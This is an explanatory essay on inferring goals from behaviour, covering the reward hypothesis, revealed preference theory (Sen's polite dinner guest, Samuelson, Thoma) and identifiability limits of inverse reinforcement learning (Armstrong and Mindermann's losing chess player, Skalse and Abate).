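Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh treat the ban on reversals as a separate condition, called memorylessness. Together with the first four conditions, it implies that each step has a reward and a positive multiplier for everything that follows. A plain sum of rewards needs a stronger condition. They therefore warn people who use inverse reinforcement learning that a reward function may describe an agent poorly unless the agent's preferences meet these conditions.

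When preferences meet all five of Bowling and colleagues' conditions, they determine the reward except for its unit. Potential shaping changed the corridor's rewards without changing the best policy, but these preferences also rank unfinished histories, and shaping can change that ranking.

The reward hypothesis is therefore true only of goals that meet the conditions. A defender could reply that breaking a condition is a mistake and not part of anyone's goal. This is plausible for the tenant, and perhaps for the gambler, but much less so for the delivery company, whose limit on breakages is an ordinary business target. Letting the reward depend on past events would not help the company. This fixes failures of the fifth condition, but even a reward based on the whole history requires the first four.

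### Defining a goal by the wanted behaviour

If a goal is just a single deterministic policy, the reward hypothesis is easy to satisfy. Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh point out that we can give the agent a reward of 1 whenever it does what the policy prescribes and −1 whenever it does anything else. The direction reward in the corridor had this form. This method works for any policy, however pointless, which is one reason some critics say that attributing goals is trivial.

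Bowling and colleagues object to defining goals in this way. They start from the computer scientist John McCarthy's definition of intelligence as the computational part of the ability to achieve goals. If the goal is already a policy, the only computation left is to carry out the policy or rewrite it in another form. To write such a reward for the delivery robot, the company would need to know every turn on the way to the customer. The robot would have no route to work out, and the reward would not help it find a new one if Mill Street closed. If the company instead specified a preference for having the parcel at the door, the robot would have to work out the route itself.

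The objection is weaker when the designer knows more than the learner. In Abel and colleagues' story, Alice may know every detail of the environment and use that knowledge to choose her acceptable policies, while Bob can learn only by trial and error. Bob still has plenty to learn, but Alice has already worked out which behaviour serves her purpose, and Bowling and colleagues consider that step central to intelligence.

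One kind of failure comes from treating a policy as a goal, and defining goals over histories instead removes it. Suppose turning right in the front room keeps the agent there forever, and Alice accepts only the policy "right in the front room, left in the back room". No reward can place this policy above "right in both rooms", because the agent never reaches the back room under either. Bowling and colleagues reply that the two policies produce the same histories, so a preference over histories can't rank one above the other.

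The original two-room task has no Markov reward even when we restate it without mentioning policies, as a preference for histories in which every turn matches.

### Form and meaning

In Abel and Ho's terms, rewards are the form of a goal and preferences over policies are its meaning. The theorem shows that Markov rewards cannot express some meanings. For example, a reward machine can express "always turn the same way", but a reward that depends only on the current room and turn cannot. Potential shaping, by contrast, changes a goal's form without changing its meaning.

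Many rewards can express the same ranking, and some rankings have no Markov reward, which might suggest that preferences are more basic than rewards. But we first have to decide what counts as a reward's meaning. In the corridor, the exit reward and the direction reward have the same best policy, so they mean the same thing if only the best policy matters. If the meaning is the full ranking of policies, they mean different things, because they rank the other policies differently. Under the exit reward, an agent that shuttles between cells 1 and 2 and an agent that pushes against the wall both get a return of 0. Under the direction reward, the first gets about 0.5 and the second gets −10.

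Preferences also have to be expressed in some form. Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan call them "just another language" for describing goals. An agent with ten rooms and two possible turns in each has 1,024 deterministic policies, all of which a complete ranking must order, but a reward that depends on the current room and turn needs only 20 numbers. If something inside the agent stores its goal, it is more likely to be a short list of rewards or a simple rule than a complete ranking. A realist about goals would therefore look for the form in which the goal is stored, while an interpretationist could be satisfied with a ranking that predicts the agent's behaviour.

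Abel and Ho leave open whether a theory of goals should start from form or meaning. Their distinction explains how a reward and a ranking can describe the same goal, but it doesn't make either basic. Starting from rewards makes calculation easier because standard methods can compute values from Markov rewards efficiently. Starting from preferences avoids ruling out goals just because they are hard to write as rewards.

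The form can also be richer than a list of numbers. Abel and Ho cite *Goals as reward-producing programs* (2025), in which Guy Davidson and colleagues describe goals as programs that calculate rewards. A program for the two rooms could store the last turn, compare it with the current one, and return 1 if they match. The same program would work in a building with fifty rooms, whereas a table of rewards would need new entries for each room.

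Different forms can also lead to different behaviour outside the cases they were written for. Suppose we have watched the agent turn left in both rooms all day. It might be maximising a reward for left turns, following the matching program, or trying to make "always left, or always right" true. We then block the left turn once, forcing the agent to turn right. If it is maximising the reward for left turns, it goes back to turning left. If it is following the program, it keeps turning right, because each repetition earns 1 and switching back would forfeit one step's reward. We can't predict its behaviour from the logical statement, which is already false and can't be made true by anything the agent does.

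## The dinner guest who leaves the last apple: choices and preferences

In the two-room task, we knew the preferences and looked for a reward that would express them. With people, we usually see the choices and have to work out the preferences. Economists call a preference inferred from actual choices a *revealed preference*. The method works for anyone whose choices fit a single ranking, but good manners can be enough to stop a person's choices from fitting one.

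*Internal Consistency of Choice* (Sen, 1993) describes a guest at a dinner table. The fruit basket reaches her with one apple left, and she takes nothing because it would be rude to take the last one. If the basket had held two apples, she would have taken one. Nobody at the table would find this odd, but no ranking of "this apple" and "nothing" fits both choices.

### The condition that the guest breaks

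Call the apples A and B. The guest's two choices are:

- from nothing and A, she chooses nothing;
- from nothing, A and B, she chooses A.

*Contraction consistency* requires that if an agent chooses an option from a menu, it still chooses that option after we remove some of the others. The guest violates this condition. She chooses A when her options are A, B and taking nothing, but she takes nothing when we remove B. Her behaviour shows *menu dependence*, meaning her choice between two options depends on what else is available.

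She also breaks the *weak axiom of revealed preference*. Under this axiom, an agent that chooses one option over a second must never choose the second over the first from another menu. She chooses A over taking nothing when the basket is fuller, but chooses taking nothing over A when it is emptier.

This assumes that A, the apple left in the emptier basket, is the one she would have taken from the fuller basket. If she had taken B instead, the ranking "B, nothing, A" would fit both choices, and she might just dislike the look of A. To find out, we would also have to offer her B on its own.

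The weak axiom comes from the economist Paul Samuelson. Beck (2024) recounts in *The Specter of Revealed Preference Theory* that economists in the 1930s explained what people bought by their preferences or utility, which nobody could observe and many thought nobody could measure. In 1938 Samuelson set out to remove both from economics and derive the same predictions about demand from conditions on observable choices.

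The weak axiom gave him only some of those predictions, because it doesn't rule out longer cycles. The tenant whose preferences between three flats formed a cycle never reverses a choice between the same two flats, and so satisfies the axiom. In 1950 Hendrik Houthakker proposed a stronger axiom that rules out such cycles, and showed that it yields everything the older theory implied about demand. Sydney Afriat later showed how to construct a utility function from a finite list of choices. This work began as an attempt to eliminate utility, but economists now use it to fit a utility function to observed choices and to predict choices from other menus.

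An economist who had only seen our guest choose from full baskets would wrongly predict that she takes the last apple. Sen argues more generally that we can't tell whether a set of choices is consistent without referring to something outside them, such as the person's objectives, values or norms. Taking an apple from a full basket but leaving the last one suggests good manners, whereas the same pattern in someone choosing between savings accounts would suggest confusion.

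### Changing the description of the options

An obvious fix is to describe the options more fully. Taking the last apple is a different act from taking one of two, so the two menus share only the option of taking nothing. Both choices fit the ranking "one of two apples, then nothing, then the last apple", so they don't violate the weak axiom.

But we can fit preferences to any choices by describing the options in more detail. Suppose another guest takes an apple when the tablecloth is blue and refuses one when it is white. We can say that he prefers an apple to nothing when the cloth is blue, and nothing to an apple when it is white. Schwarz, in *Objects of revealed preference*, extends this to options such as taking an apple on a Monday afternoon in Paris when the alternative is a banana. When options are described in this much detail, the same option never appears in two different choice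 situations. No one can then violate the weak axiom, which applies only when options recur, and we can't use the ranking to predict the next choice.

Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, describe a shopper who buys ten apples and then two oranges. A utility function that values apples above oranges could explain this, but so could one that assigns a utility of one to exactly that sequence of purchases. The second explanation is uninformative in the same way as rewarding an agent for following its own policy. Preferences over complete histories, which Bowling and colleagues used, have a similar advantage and drawback. A history records how many apples were in the basket, so the polite guest's preferences are easy to express, but an observer will never see her choose between the same two complete histories twice.

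The philosopher John Broome proposed limiting redescription by treating two outcomes as different only if they differ in a way that makes it rational to prefer one to the other. The polite guest is consistent under this rule because leaving an apple for someone else is a reason to prefer nothing to the last apple. The colour of the cloth gives no such reason, so the other guest's choices are still inconsistent.

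Broome's limit gives the consistency conditions some content again, but to apply it we need a view about which preferences are rational. We can't get that view from a record of choices, which supports Sen's point. The limit is also more useful for judging rationality than for predicting behaviour. If the other guest cares about tablecloths, even if that is foolish, we will predict his behaviour better by including the cloth in the description.

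If the aim is prediction, we could instead describe options by any feature that the agent's preferences respond to, as the philosopher Roberto Fumagalli proposes. The tablecloth could then count, but we would need to know something about the agent's preferences before we could describe the options we hoped to infer them from. Schwarz notes that economists usually avoid this problem by assuming that people care only about bundles of goods. That assumption lets the same option appear in more than one choice, but it is wrong for a guest who cares about what she leaves for other people.

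Bossert and Suzumura (2008), in *External Norms and Rationality of Choice*, leave the options as they are and add a norm. They represent the norm as a list of pairs, each made up of a menu and an option the agent may not choose from it. Here the list has one entry, which forbids taking A from the menu of A and nothing. The guest then chooses the best of the remaining options. She can always rank an apple above nothing, because the option she chooses only has to be at least as good as the other permitted options. If the list is empty, this reduces to the standard theory.

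Bossert and Suzumura place almost no restrictions on where the list comes from, so it can trivialise the theory as easily as redescription can. We could forbid every option the agent didn't choose and say it was indifferent between all the options. The explanation is informative only if we have evidence of the norm besides the choices themselves, such as the guest telling her children not to take the last apple.

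### Choices depend on beliefs as well

Sen's other example is an invitation to tea from a distant acquaintance. The guest accepts when the choice is between tea and staying at home, but stays at home when the acquaintance also offers cocaine. This too breaks contraction consistency, but she changes her choice because she has learned something about her host from the menu, rather than out of good manners.

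Bossert and Suzumura explain these choices by distinguishing the options on the menu from the outcomes they may lead to. The guest ranks tea in a house without drugs first, then staying at home, then tea in a house with drugs, and cocaine last. When the host offers only tea, the guest thinks she will probably get her favourite outcome and is willing to take the risk. Once the host mentions cocaine, she knows that accepting tea would get her the third outcome, which she ranks below staying at home. The mention of cocaine changes her beliefs but not her ranking of the outcomes.

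The same could be true of the apples. A guest might think a lone apple in a bowl is an ornament but assume that two are there to eat. She would make the same choices as the polite guest without caring about manners.

Hausman (2000), in *Revealed preference, belief, and game theory*, argued that economists should abandon the notion of revealed preference. In a later book he illustrates the role of belief with Romeo, who finds Juliet apparently dead and drinks poison. She is alive, so he could have lived with her, but he thought his only alternative to death was life without her. It would be absurd to conclude from his choice that he preferred death to life with Juliet.

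Romeo's choice to die could mean that he prefers death to life with Juliet and correctly believes she is alive, or that he prefers death to life without her and wrongly believes she is dead. We can't infer his preferences from his choice without knowing his beliefs, or his beliefs without knowing his preferences. Romeo reasons soundly from what he believes, so this difficulty differs from the one posed by people who reason badly, such as the losing chess player in the next case.

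Beliefs also come in degrees. Schwarz considers an apple that may be made of wax, where the choice depends on how confident we are that it is real and how bad it would be to take a wax one. Suppose that, for a guest, taking a real apple is worth 1, leaving it is worth 0, and biting into wax is worth −4. She takes the apple only if she is more than 80% sure it is real. If biting into wax is worth −1 instead, the threshold is 50%. A guest who leaves the apple might therefore be 70% sure it is real and value biting into wax at −4, or be 40% sure and value it at −1.

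More choices can help. Suppose each guest can win a bottle of wine by betting either that the apple is real or that a coin will land heads. The guest who is 70% sure the apple is real should bet on the apple, and the one who is 40% sure should bet on the coin. The statistician Leonard Savage built a theory on choices like these. In his theory, a rich enough set of consistent preferences between gambles determines both an agent's probabilities and its utilities. This weakens the claim that choices can never separate beliefs from preferences.

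But Savage's method requires the observer to know which gamble each act represents for the agent. We have to describe the act as something like "taking the thing that looks like an apple", because, as Schwarz points out, "taking the apple" already rules out wax. If the guest thinks that the host will replace a wax apple with a real one, the same movement of her hand is a different gamble. So the observer still needs to know something about her beliefs before the measurements begin.

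### In defence of revealed preference

Economists can accept much of this and still hold that preferences are patterns in choice. Thoma's *In defence of revealed preference theory* (2020) concedes that economists need to know some of an agent's beliefs, but only to describe the options. According to Beck, Thoma sets two conditions on these descriptions. They should agree with what the agent believes about the available acts and their consequences, as long as those beliefs are consistent. They should also include any feature the agent perceives that would change the agent's choice.

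Romeo's options are then death and life without Juliet, and the dinner guest's are nothing and the last apple. Once the options are right, an economist can record what each person chooses without asking what motivates it. According to Thoma, this approach helps economists because they don't have to rely on disputed theories about how people make decisions, and they can use the same model for people who decide in different ways. It also keeps economics clearly separate from psychology.

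If the aim is prediction, her second condition handles redescription better than Broome's limit does. We can vary the tablecloth and the day of the week, and leave out of the description whatever makes no difference to the choice. The same options then come up again, so the ranking can predict new choices. But the weak axiom becomes a poor test of consistency, because whenever someone seems to reverse a choice, we can look for another feature to include.

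Beck objects that this condition indirectly reintroduces motives. The number of apples changes the guest's choice because she cares about leaving one, so including that number already uses information about her preferences. Thoma could reply that an experimenter can discover that a feature matters without knowing why. That seems right for the number of apples, since we can add one and see whether her choice changes. But the reply is harder to defend as an account of the guest herself, because her reason for leaving the apple is part of what we wanted to know.

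Beck also makes the common objection that a pattern in someone's choices can't explain those choices. If "she prefers nothing to the last apple" only means that she leaves the last apple, the preference can't be what causes her to leave it. Vredenburgh (2020) replies in *A unificationist defence of revealed preferences* that this objection relies on the wrong view of explanation. On a unificationist view, we explain things by showing that many of them fit a few common patterns. A ranking that covers the guest's behaviour with apples, cake and chairs would be an explanation in this sense, even if it identified no cause.

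### Behaviourist and mentalist readings

Dietrich and List (2016), in *Mentalism versus behaviourism in economics*, distinguish two claims that people often confuse. One is that economists should use only choices as evidence. The other is that preferences are nothing more than patterns in choice. An economist could accept the first and reject the second, just as an archaeologist has only pots and broken tools as evidence but draws conclusions about how people lived.

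Dietrich and List use *behaviourism* for the view that preferences and beliefs are ways of redescribing behaviour, and *mentalism* for the view that they are real states that help to produce it. They defend mentalism by appealing to ordinary scientific practice. Scientists provisionally accept whatever their best theories refer to, such as electrons, unless they have separate reasons to doubt those theories. The best theories of economic decisions refer to preferences and beliefs, so economists should provisionally accept these too. Economists need not look for preferences and beliefs in particular brain processes, because what makes a state a preference is largely that it motivates action.

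The weak point of the mentalist argument is that it leaves open how much of a successful theory we should take literally. Dietrich and List agree that most economists attach no meaning to a utility function's zero point or unit. A behaviourist can say that the whole function is just a calculating device too. To answer this, mentalists need evidence that distinguishes between mental states that would lead to the same choices.

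Dietrich and List discuss a variant of Sen's story. A dinner guest offered a large, a medium and a small apple takes the medium one. Offered only the medium and the small one, he takes the small one, although at home he always takes the larger. He might be following a rule of politeness or trying to win approval, or he might have complicated preferences about combinations of an apple and the set it is offered in. A strict behaviourist would regard these explanations as the same theory if they predict the same choices in every possible situation. Dietrich and List reply that the explanations attribute different mental processes to the guest, and would lead us to expect different answers if we asked him and he replied honestly.

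In practice, the explanations rarely predict all the same behaviour. We could test them by leaving the guest alone with the fruit. He should take the largest apple if he wants approval, but leave it if he has made the rule his own. Behaviourists can use this test too, since it only involves another choice. They differ from mentalists over whether the guest already had one of these motives before the test, and whether his own account of it should count as evidence. A realist about goals would agree with mentalists that he already had one. An interpretationist would be more interested in which attribution best explains all of his behaviour, including what he says.

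### Preferences built from reasons

Even if preferences are real mental states, they may not be the most basic ones. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that people construct their preferences from values and reasons. They call preference a "thin" concept because it only ranks one option above another, whereas "thick" concepts such as health, beauty and helpfulness describe an option as well as evaluating it. For example, two guests might both prefer taking nothing to taking the last apple, one because she is considerate and the other because he is on a diet.

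They suggest modelling a decision in three stages. A person first *evaluates* the options by each value separately. She then *commensurates* these evaluations, weighing them against each other to rank the options where she can. Finally, she *decides* using that ranking. At the dinner table, our guest might judge the apple by how good it would taste and by what taking it would mean for the others. If there are two apples in the basket, she can take one and still leave one for the others, so she takes it for the taste. If there is only one, her consideration for the others outweighs the taste, and she leaves it. Her values are the same in both cases, but the ranking they produce depends on the menu.

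A utility function with several inputs, such as taste and consideration, could explain some of this. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues give two reasons for going beyond utility functions. A utility function always produces a complete ranking, which people with conflicting values may not have. Also, many values are not simple features of an option. To judge whether an act is helpful, for example, we have to work out what the other person is trying to do and whether the act would contribute to it.

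The proposal doesn't fully describe how people decide. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues accept that people don't go through all three stages every time, and that a polite guest may leave the last apple out of habit. They also allow that reasons can include plain desires, such as wanting to avoid pain, so some preferences may have no further reason behind them. And they acknowledge that a person's decisions alone may not be enough to identify their values. They suggest that AI systems that have to learn what people want could draw on language models' knowledge of how people use evaluative words.

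So choices leave values underdetermined too, in some ways more so than preferences, since many combinations of values and weights produce the same ranking. But values give us a better basis for predicting choices from unfamiliar menus. A ranking can completely describe someone's goal if it already covers every situation. The rankings we infer from choices never do, so we have to extend them by deciding which new options resemble the old ones in ways that matter to the chooser, and for that we need to know her reasons.

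Suppose the host whispers to our guest that there is a crate of apples in the kitchen. The ranking "one of two apples, then nothing, then the last apple" doesn't settle whether the apple in front of her still counts as the last one. If she was leaving it for someone else, she can now take it. If she was worried about looking greedy, she will probably leave it, because nobody else at the table knows about the crate.

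## The losing chess player: goals and mistakes

The dinner guest's choices made sense once we knew her beliefs and values. A mistake is harder to interpret, because it can look just like the successful pursuit of a different goal.

A chess player has a winning position, but her king is stuck behind its own pawns and only her queen guards the back row. She uses the queen to take a rook, and her opponent checkmates her on the next move. Moving a pawn to give the king an escape square would have won. Most spectators would say she wanted to win and overlooked the checkmate. But perhaps she wanted to lose, to cheer up a younger opponent, and planned it well. Or perhaps she has no goal and just follows the rule "take whatever you can".

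In her next game she can take a bishop. This time taking wins, every other move loses, and she takes. A player who wanted to lose and calculated perfectly would have left the bishop alone. But she could still want to lose, if she wrongly thinks that the side with more pieces usually loses. We can write each reading as a reward and a planner, where the planner includes any false beliefs and oversights:

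| Reading | Reward | Planner | First game | Second game |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wants to win, plans badly | 1 for a win, 0 for a loss | Expects the side with more pieces to win | Takes | Takes |
| Wants to lose, plans well | 1 for a loss, 0 for a win | Calculates everything correctly | Takes | Declines |
| Wants to lose, plans badly | 1 for a loss, 0 for a win | Expects the side with more pieces to lose | Takes | Takes |
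| Has no goal, follows a rule | 0 for everything | Takes whatever it can, whatever the reward | Takes | Takes |

### Every goal fits some way of planning

In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) call a planner and a reward *compatible* with a policy if the planner turns that reward into exactly that policy. They assume the observer already knows the environment and what the person would do in every situation, so watching the person for longer would add no information.

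Their first theorem is that for any policy and any reward, some planner is compatible with both. The proof takes one line, since one possible planner produces this policy whatever the reward. Behaviour can therefore rule out combinations of a planner and a reward, as the second game did, but it can never rule out a reward. Conversely, any planner that can produce the policy does so for at least one reward.

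The problem doesn't depend on the contrived-looking planner in the proof. With two games and two options in each, taking or declining a piece, there are four policies. Suppose the player might want to win, want to lose, or not care. A planner assigns a policy to each of these three rewards, so there are 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 planners. For each reward, 16 of the planners make her take both pieces. An observer who considered all 64 planners equally likely would learn nothing about her goal from her moves.

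This is a *no-free-lunch* result, meaning that no method of inference can succeed without assumptions about the problem. Armstrong and Mindermann compare it to David Hume's claim that we can't derive what ought to be from what is.

Observing an optimal agent in more environments can narrow down its reward, but that doesn't work here. A new environment only adds situations to the policy, and the theorem applies to the longer policy too. Suppose we show the player the checkmate before she moves, and she moves the pawn instead. She may have wanted to win all along, but a player who wanted to lose and misunderstood our explanation could have made the same move. We would conclude that she wanted to win because we assume that people generally use information to get what they want, and we didn't get that assumption from her moves.

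The ambiguity matters to anyone who wants to help her. *Regret* is the return she loses when a helper follows some policy instead of the best one for her actual reward. Tom Everitt and colleagues proved in 2017 that for every policy there is some reward under which its regret is at least half of the largest regret possible under any policy and reward, so a helper who knows nothing about her reward can't avoid the risk of a large regret.

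For example, suppose the helper chooses between two moves, each worth something between −1 and 1. If one move is worth −1 and the other 1, a helper who picks the worse move has a regret of 2, the largest possible. A helper who tosses a coin gets 0 on average, for a regret of 1, and no other policy has a smaller worst-case regret. This bound is for the least favourable reward, so we can't infer from it how badly a typical helper would do.

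### Why simplicity doesn't identify the goal

When several theories fit the evidence, scientists often prefer the simplest, a principle known as Occam's razor. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by *Kolmogorov complexity*, the length of the shortest computer program that outputs a description of something. They then construct three *degenerate* pairs, which fit any policy but explain nothing about it:

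- a reward of 0 for everything, with a planner that produces the policy whatever the reward;
- a reward of 1 for doing what the policy prescribes and 0 for anything else, with a planner that takes the highest immediate reward;
- a reward of −1 for doing what the policy prescribes and 0 for anything else, with a planner that takes the *lowest* immediate reward.

According to the first two pairs, the chess player has never made a mistake. According to the last, she has never done anything else.

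All three are close to the simplest pair that fits. Suppose the shortest program for her whole policy, covering every position she could face, is 1,000,000 bits long. We can turn any compatible pair into a program for the policy by adding an instruction to apply the planner to the reward. If that instruction takes 100 bits, no compatible pair can be shorter than 999,900 bits. If turning the policy into a degenerate pair also takes 100 bits, each degenerate pair is at most 1,000,100 bits long, which is within 200 bits of the minimum.

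A goal and its exact opposite are also about equally simple. If we reverse the sign of every reward in any compatible pair, and make the planner reverse the signs back before it plans, the behaviour stays the same and the program grows by only a couple of instructions. The same instructions turn the new pair back into the old one, so neither pair can be much simpler than the other.

Descriptions that are "about equally simple" can still differ greatly in probability. Under a standard simplicity prior, each additional bit halves a theory's probability, so 20 bits of pointless sign changes would make it about a million times less likely. People routinely use Occam's razor to dismiss theories with this kind of twist. But this helps identify the player's goal only if the true description is the one without the twist, and nothing guarantees that. "Wants to win and expects the side with more pieces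 to win" is no simpler than "wants to lose and expects the side with more pieces to lose". Choosing the wrong description also matters more here than in most other cases. A double negation in a theory of physics leaves its predictions unchanged, but a helper who takes the reward from the wrong pair and plans competently will make the player lose.

Complexity also depends on the programming language. Somebody could design a language in which the single character "0" stands for the true planner and reward, making that pair the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann exclude such languages by requiring that basic operations, such as reversing a sign or finding a maximum, have short programs. This seems a modest requirement, though there is no accepted definition of a reasonable language. A language with short words for "oversight" and "blunder" might well favour the right answer, but only because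 its designer had built in a view of what counts as a mistake.

Other measures of simplicity have similar problems. Limiting only the reward's complexity doesn't exclude the first degenerate pair, whose reward is 0 everywhere, and limiting only the planner's complexity doesn't exclude the other two. If complexity includes running time as well as program length, the first pair is still near the minimum complexity, and so are the other two if planners have access to the program that computes the reward.

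### The part that remains a conjecture

These results show that simplicity may not distinguish right answers from wrong ones. To show that it favours the wrong ones, we also need to know that the *reasonable* pair, which matches human judgements about goals and mistakes, is much more complex than the degenerate pairs. Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture this and give three arguments for it.

The first argument is that human biases are intricate. In an experiment by Dan Ariely and colleagues, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. A reasonable pair has to include the correct size of every such effect. The second argument is that people disagree about what counts as a mistake. Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky found that people disagreed about which choice was rational in the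 Allais paradox, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument. A reasonable pair therefore has to specify one judgement out of many. The third argument is that people have studied rationality for thousands of years without finding a simple procedure that separates goals from mistakes.

These arguments show that the reasonable pair is complex, but the policy is complex too. It already includes the effect of every social security number on the price of every chocolate. The shortest program for a person's behaviour may be a sensible planner applied to a sensible reward, and the proofs don't rule this out. Any degenerate pair would then consist of that program plus some extra instructions, so the reasonable pair would be the simplest.

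A defender of the conjecture can reply that the reasonable pair contains more information than the policy, because it also specifies how large a mistake the player makes in each position. Similarly, a compressed file that unpacks into two unrelated pictures must be larger than one that unpacks into only the first. But this reply assumes that the mistakes are unrelated to the policy, meaning that no short program could work them out from it, and that is the point in dispute. Nobody has found such a program, but we also have no complete human policy to test one on.

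The conjecture is still plausible, partly because a brain may not consist of a planner and a reward. The shortest program for the chess player's behaviour might have dozens of parts, and we would have to decide which of them to call her goals. One reviewer of *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* thought the submitted version needed more rigorous support for an assumption of this kind, but found the explanation in the author response convincing (reviews published by NIPS, 2018). The reviewer also thought that the no-free-lunch result added little to Everitt's, and that the results about simplicity were the main contribution.

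Another objection is that the same argument would make Occam's razor useless in physics, which few people believe. Physicists explain events by combining laws with initial conditions, and we could invent degenerate pairs there too, such as a "law" that lists everything that ever happens, whatever the initial conditions. One difference is that a physicist can drop a ball from several heights and see the same laws act on different initial conditions, but we can't watch the chess player's planner work on a different reward. Offering her £1,000 to lose doesn't change her reward function, which already includes how much she cares about money. It puts her in a new situation, which her policy also covers.

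### What the policy leaves out

The theorem concerns what an observer can learn from a policy, but a person also has a brain that produces the policy. Armstrong and Mindermann illustrate the difference with a hand of poker. Alice's hand loses only if Bob holds two particular cards, but Bob has been betting very confidently. She could fold, but she calls his bet, which means they compare hands.

Alice may want money and have judged from the cards that she will probably win. Or she may want to flatter Bob by letting him win a large pot, and have judged from his confidence that he has the two cards. For this hand, one reward is the exact negative of the other. Suppose we can read the program Alice is running. One program estimates her chance of winning from the cards and calls if it is above 50%. Another estimates it from Bob's behaviour and calls if it is *below* 50%. The two programs make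 the same decision here, but reading hers would tell us which goal she has.

This works only if the variable labelled "chance of winning" really represents that, and the variables in a brain aren't labelled. Evidence about mechanisms therefore needs interpretation too, but it can distinguish between pairs that no amount of behaviour could. If we could establish that the chess player noticed the checkmate before she took the rook, we would have good reason to doubt that taking it was an oversight.

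A realist about goals can therefore accept the theorem and still hold that the player wanted to win, because something inside her played the right causal role. Interpretationists have a harder problem, because if opposite goals predict her behaviour equally well, they need a standard other than predictive accuracy for choosing the best explanation.

### Charity and other assumptions

Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that we need assumptions about which rewards are likely and what counts as roughly rational behaviour. They call these *normative assumptions*, and observation alone can't supply them. People often agree about what others want and where they go wrong, so they must already share some of these assumptions. Applying them feels easy, but, like many social skills, they are very hard to program.

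Philosophers had already made a similar move in the theory of meaning. In *Radical Interpretation* (1973), Donald Davidson considered how we could understand the speakers of a completely unknown language. We need to know what they believe to work out what their sentences mean, and vice versa. Davidson's solution, the *principle of charity*, was to assume that the speakers are mostly right and consistent by our own standards, and then look for meanings that fit.

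The philosopher David Lewis extended the problem to desires in a 1974 paper with the same title. He asked how the physical facts about a man called Karl could determine what Karl believes, wants and means. One of his principles was that Karl's beliefs and desires should give him good reasons for what he does. Another, his version of charity, was that Karl should have the beliefs and desires that someone with his history ought to have. Lewis later stressed that fitting the behaviour is not enough, because perverse attributions can fit it equally well. By the principle of charity, we should attribute to someone a desire for a long life, for example, rather than a desire for a long life unless one was born on a Monday.

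The principle of charity counts against the reading that the player wants to lose and expects extra pieces to lose games, since it gives her both an unusual desire and a foolish belief. The ordinary reading, that she wants to win, requires only that she made a common oversight. Charity has to cover her desires as well as her reasoning, because if we cared only about making her first game look well planned, we would conclude that she wanted to lose.

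Davidson and Lewis start from different evidence and give charity different roles. Davidson thought we couldn't interpret anyone without charity, so he didn't treat it as a hypothesis we might later give up. Lewis allowed himself every physical fact about Karl, including facts about Karl's brain, so the theorem about policies doesn't directly apply to his problem. Neither gives a procedure precise enough to program. Someone building a system to infer goals still has to decide how much foolishness to attribute to an agent in order to attribute a more ordinary desire to it.

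Researchers can also learn people's biases from data instead of writing such assumptions by hand. Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, trained a neural network to imitate the planner behind a set of demonstrations and used it to infer the reward. This approach still requires assumptions, because the learner needs either some tasks with known rewards, to learn how the planner behaves, or a starting point such as a nearly rational planner.

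Shah and colleagues found that learning the planner could give better inferences than assuming the wrong bias. But this gain was much smaller than the loss from replacing an exact planning method with an approximate one that a network could learn. They recommend combining learning with known facts about human biases.

A known bias can even help an observer work out what someone prefers. Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, describe a person who has to risk falling into a hole to reach either of two rewards. A rational person stays away from the hole whichever reward is larger, so we learn nothing about which one they prefer. An optimist takes the risk and heads for the larger reward. But the observer has to know that the person is optimistic, or the same move could suggest that they don't mind falling.

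### Slightly wrong models of the planner

In practice, most methods assume that people are either optimal or Boltzmann-rational, so that serious mistakes are rarer than minor ones. This too is a normative assumption, and it fails when mistakes are systematic. Suppose winning is worth 1, losing is worth 0, and an observer assumes β = 4. The observer then expects the player to take the rook and lose only about 1.8% of the time. If she falls for the same checkmate in three games running, which has a probability of about six in a million under this assumption, the observer will soon conclude that she values rooks more than winning.

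*Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) examines how wrong a model of the planner can be before the inferred reward becomes unreliable. By the paper's standard, a model that assumes perfect optimality tolerates no error. With the Boltzmann model, the inferred reward still ranks all policies correctly even if β is wrong. If we need only the best policy, the Boltzmann model also tolerates some other errors, provided the person takes each action at least some of the time and the best one most often. The chess player doesn't meet this condition, because in her first position she usually chooses the losing move.

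Neither model is robust to even a tiny error in the discount factor. Suppose the agent in the three-cell corridor has a discount factor of 0.9, but the observer assumes 0.89. The observer cannot detect potential shaping based on 0.89, and so might infer a reward of 890 for stepping from cell 1 to cell 2, −990 for leaving through the exit, and −1,000 for stepping back. With a discount factor of 0.89, walking to the exit returns 890 − 0.89 × 990 = 8.9, so this reward fits an agent that always walks right. With the agent's actual discount factor, the same walk returns 890 − 0.9 × 990 = −1. A helper who used this reward with the correct discount factor would make the agent stand against the wall forever.

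Skalse and Abate prove that small errors about how the environment works can have equally serious effects. These are worst-case results, and an algorithm that avoided very large rewards wouldn't choose the one above. Skalse and Abate also show that a slight error in the observed policy can reverse the inferred goal, but their proof relies on agents that hardly care what happens. If somebody chooses left 50.1% of the time, a small sampling error can make it look as though they prefer right. In experiments, Chan and colleagues found that wrong models of human bias could cause large errors in the inferred reward, and that more accurate models reduced those errors.

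All of these models discount the future *exponentially*, by the same factor at every step. Evidence from psychology and economics suggests that people's behaviour is closer to *hyperbolic* discounting, which divides a reward t steps away by 1 + kt for some constant k. This can make a person's preferences change over time. *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (Skalse and Abate, 2025) gives an example. Buying a gym membership has a reward of −1, exercising has −16, enjoying the benefits afterwards has 30, and going home has 0. With k = 1, buying and then exercising is worth −1 − 16/2 + 30/3 = 1 at the start, which beats going home. Once the person has bought the membership, exercising is worth −16 + 30/2 = −1, so going home is better.

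The same reward and discounting lead to three policies. A *resolute* person sticks to the original plan and exercises. A *naive* person buys the membership, expecting to use it, and then goes home. A *sophisticated* person foresees going home and doesn't buy the membership. An observer who assumed exponential discounting might conclude that the naive person values owning a gym membership for its own sake.

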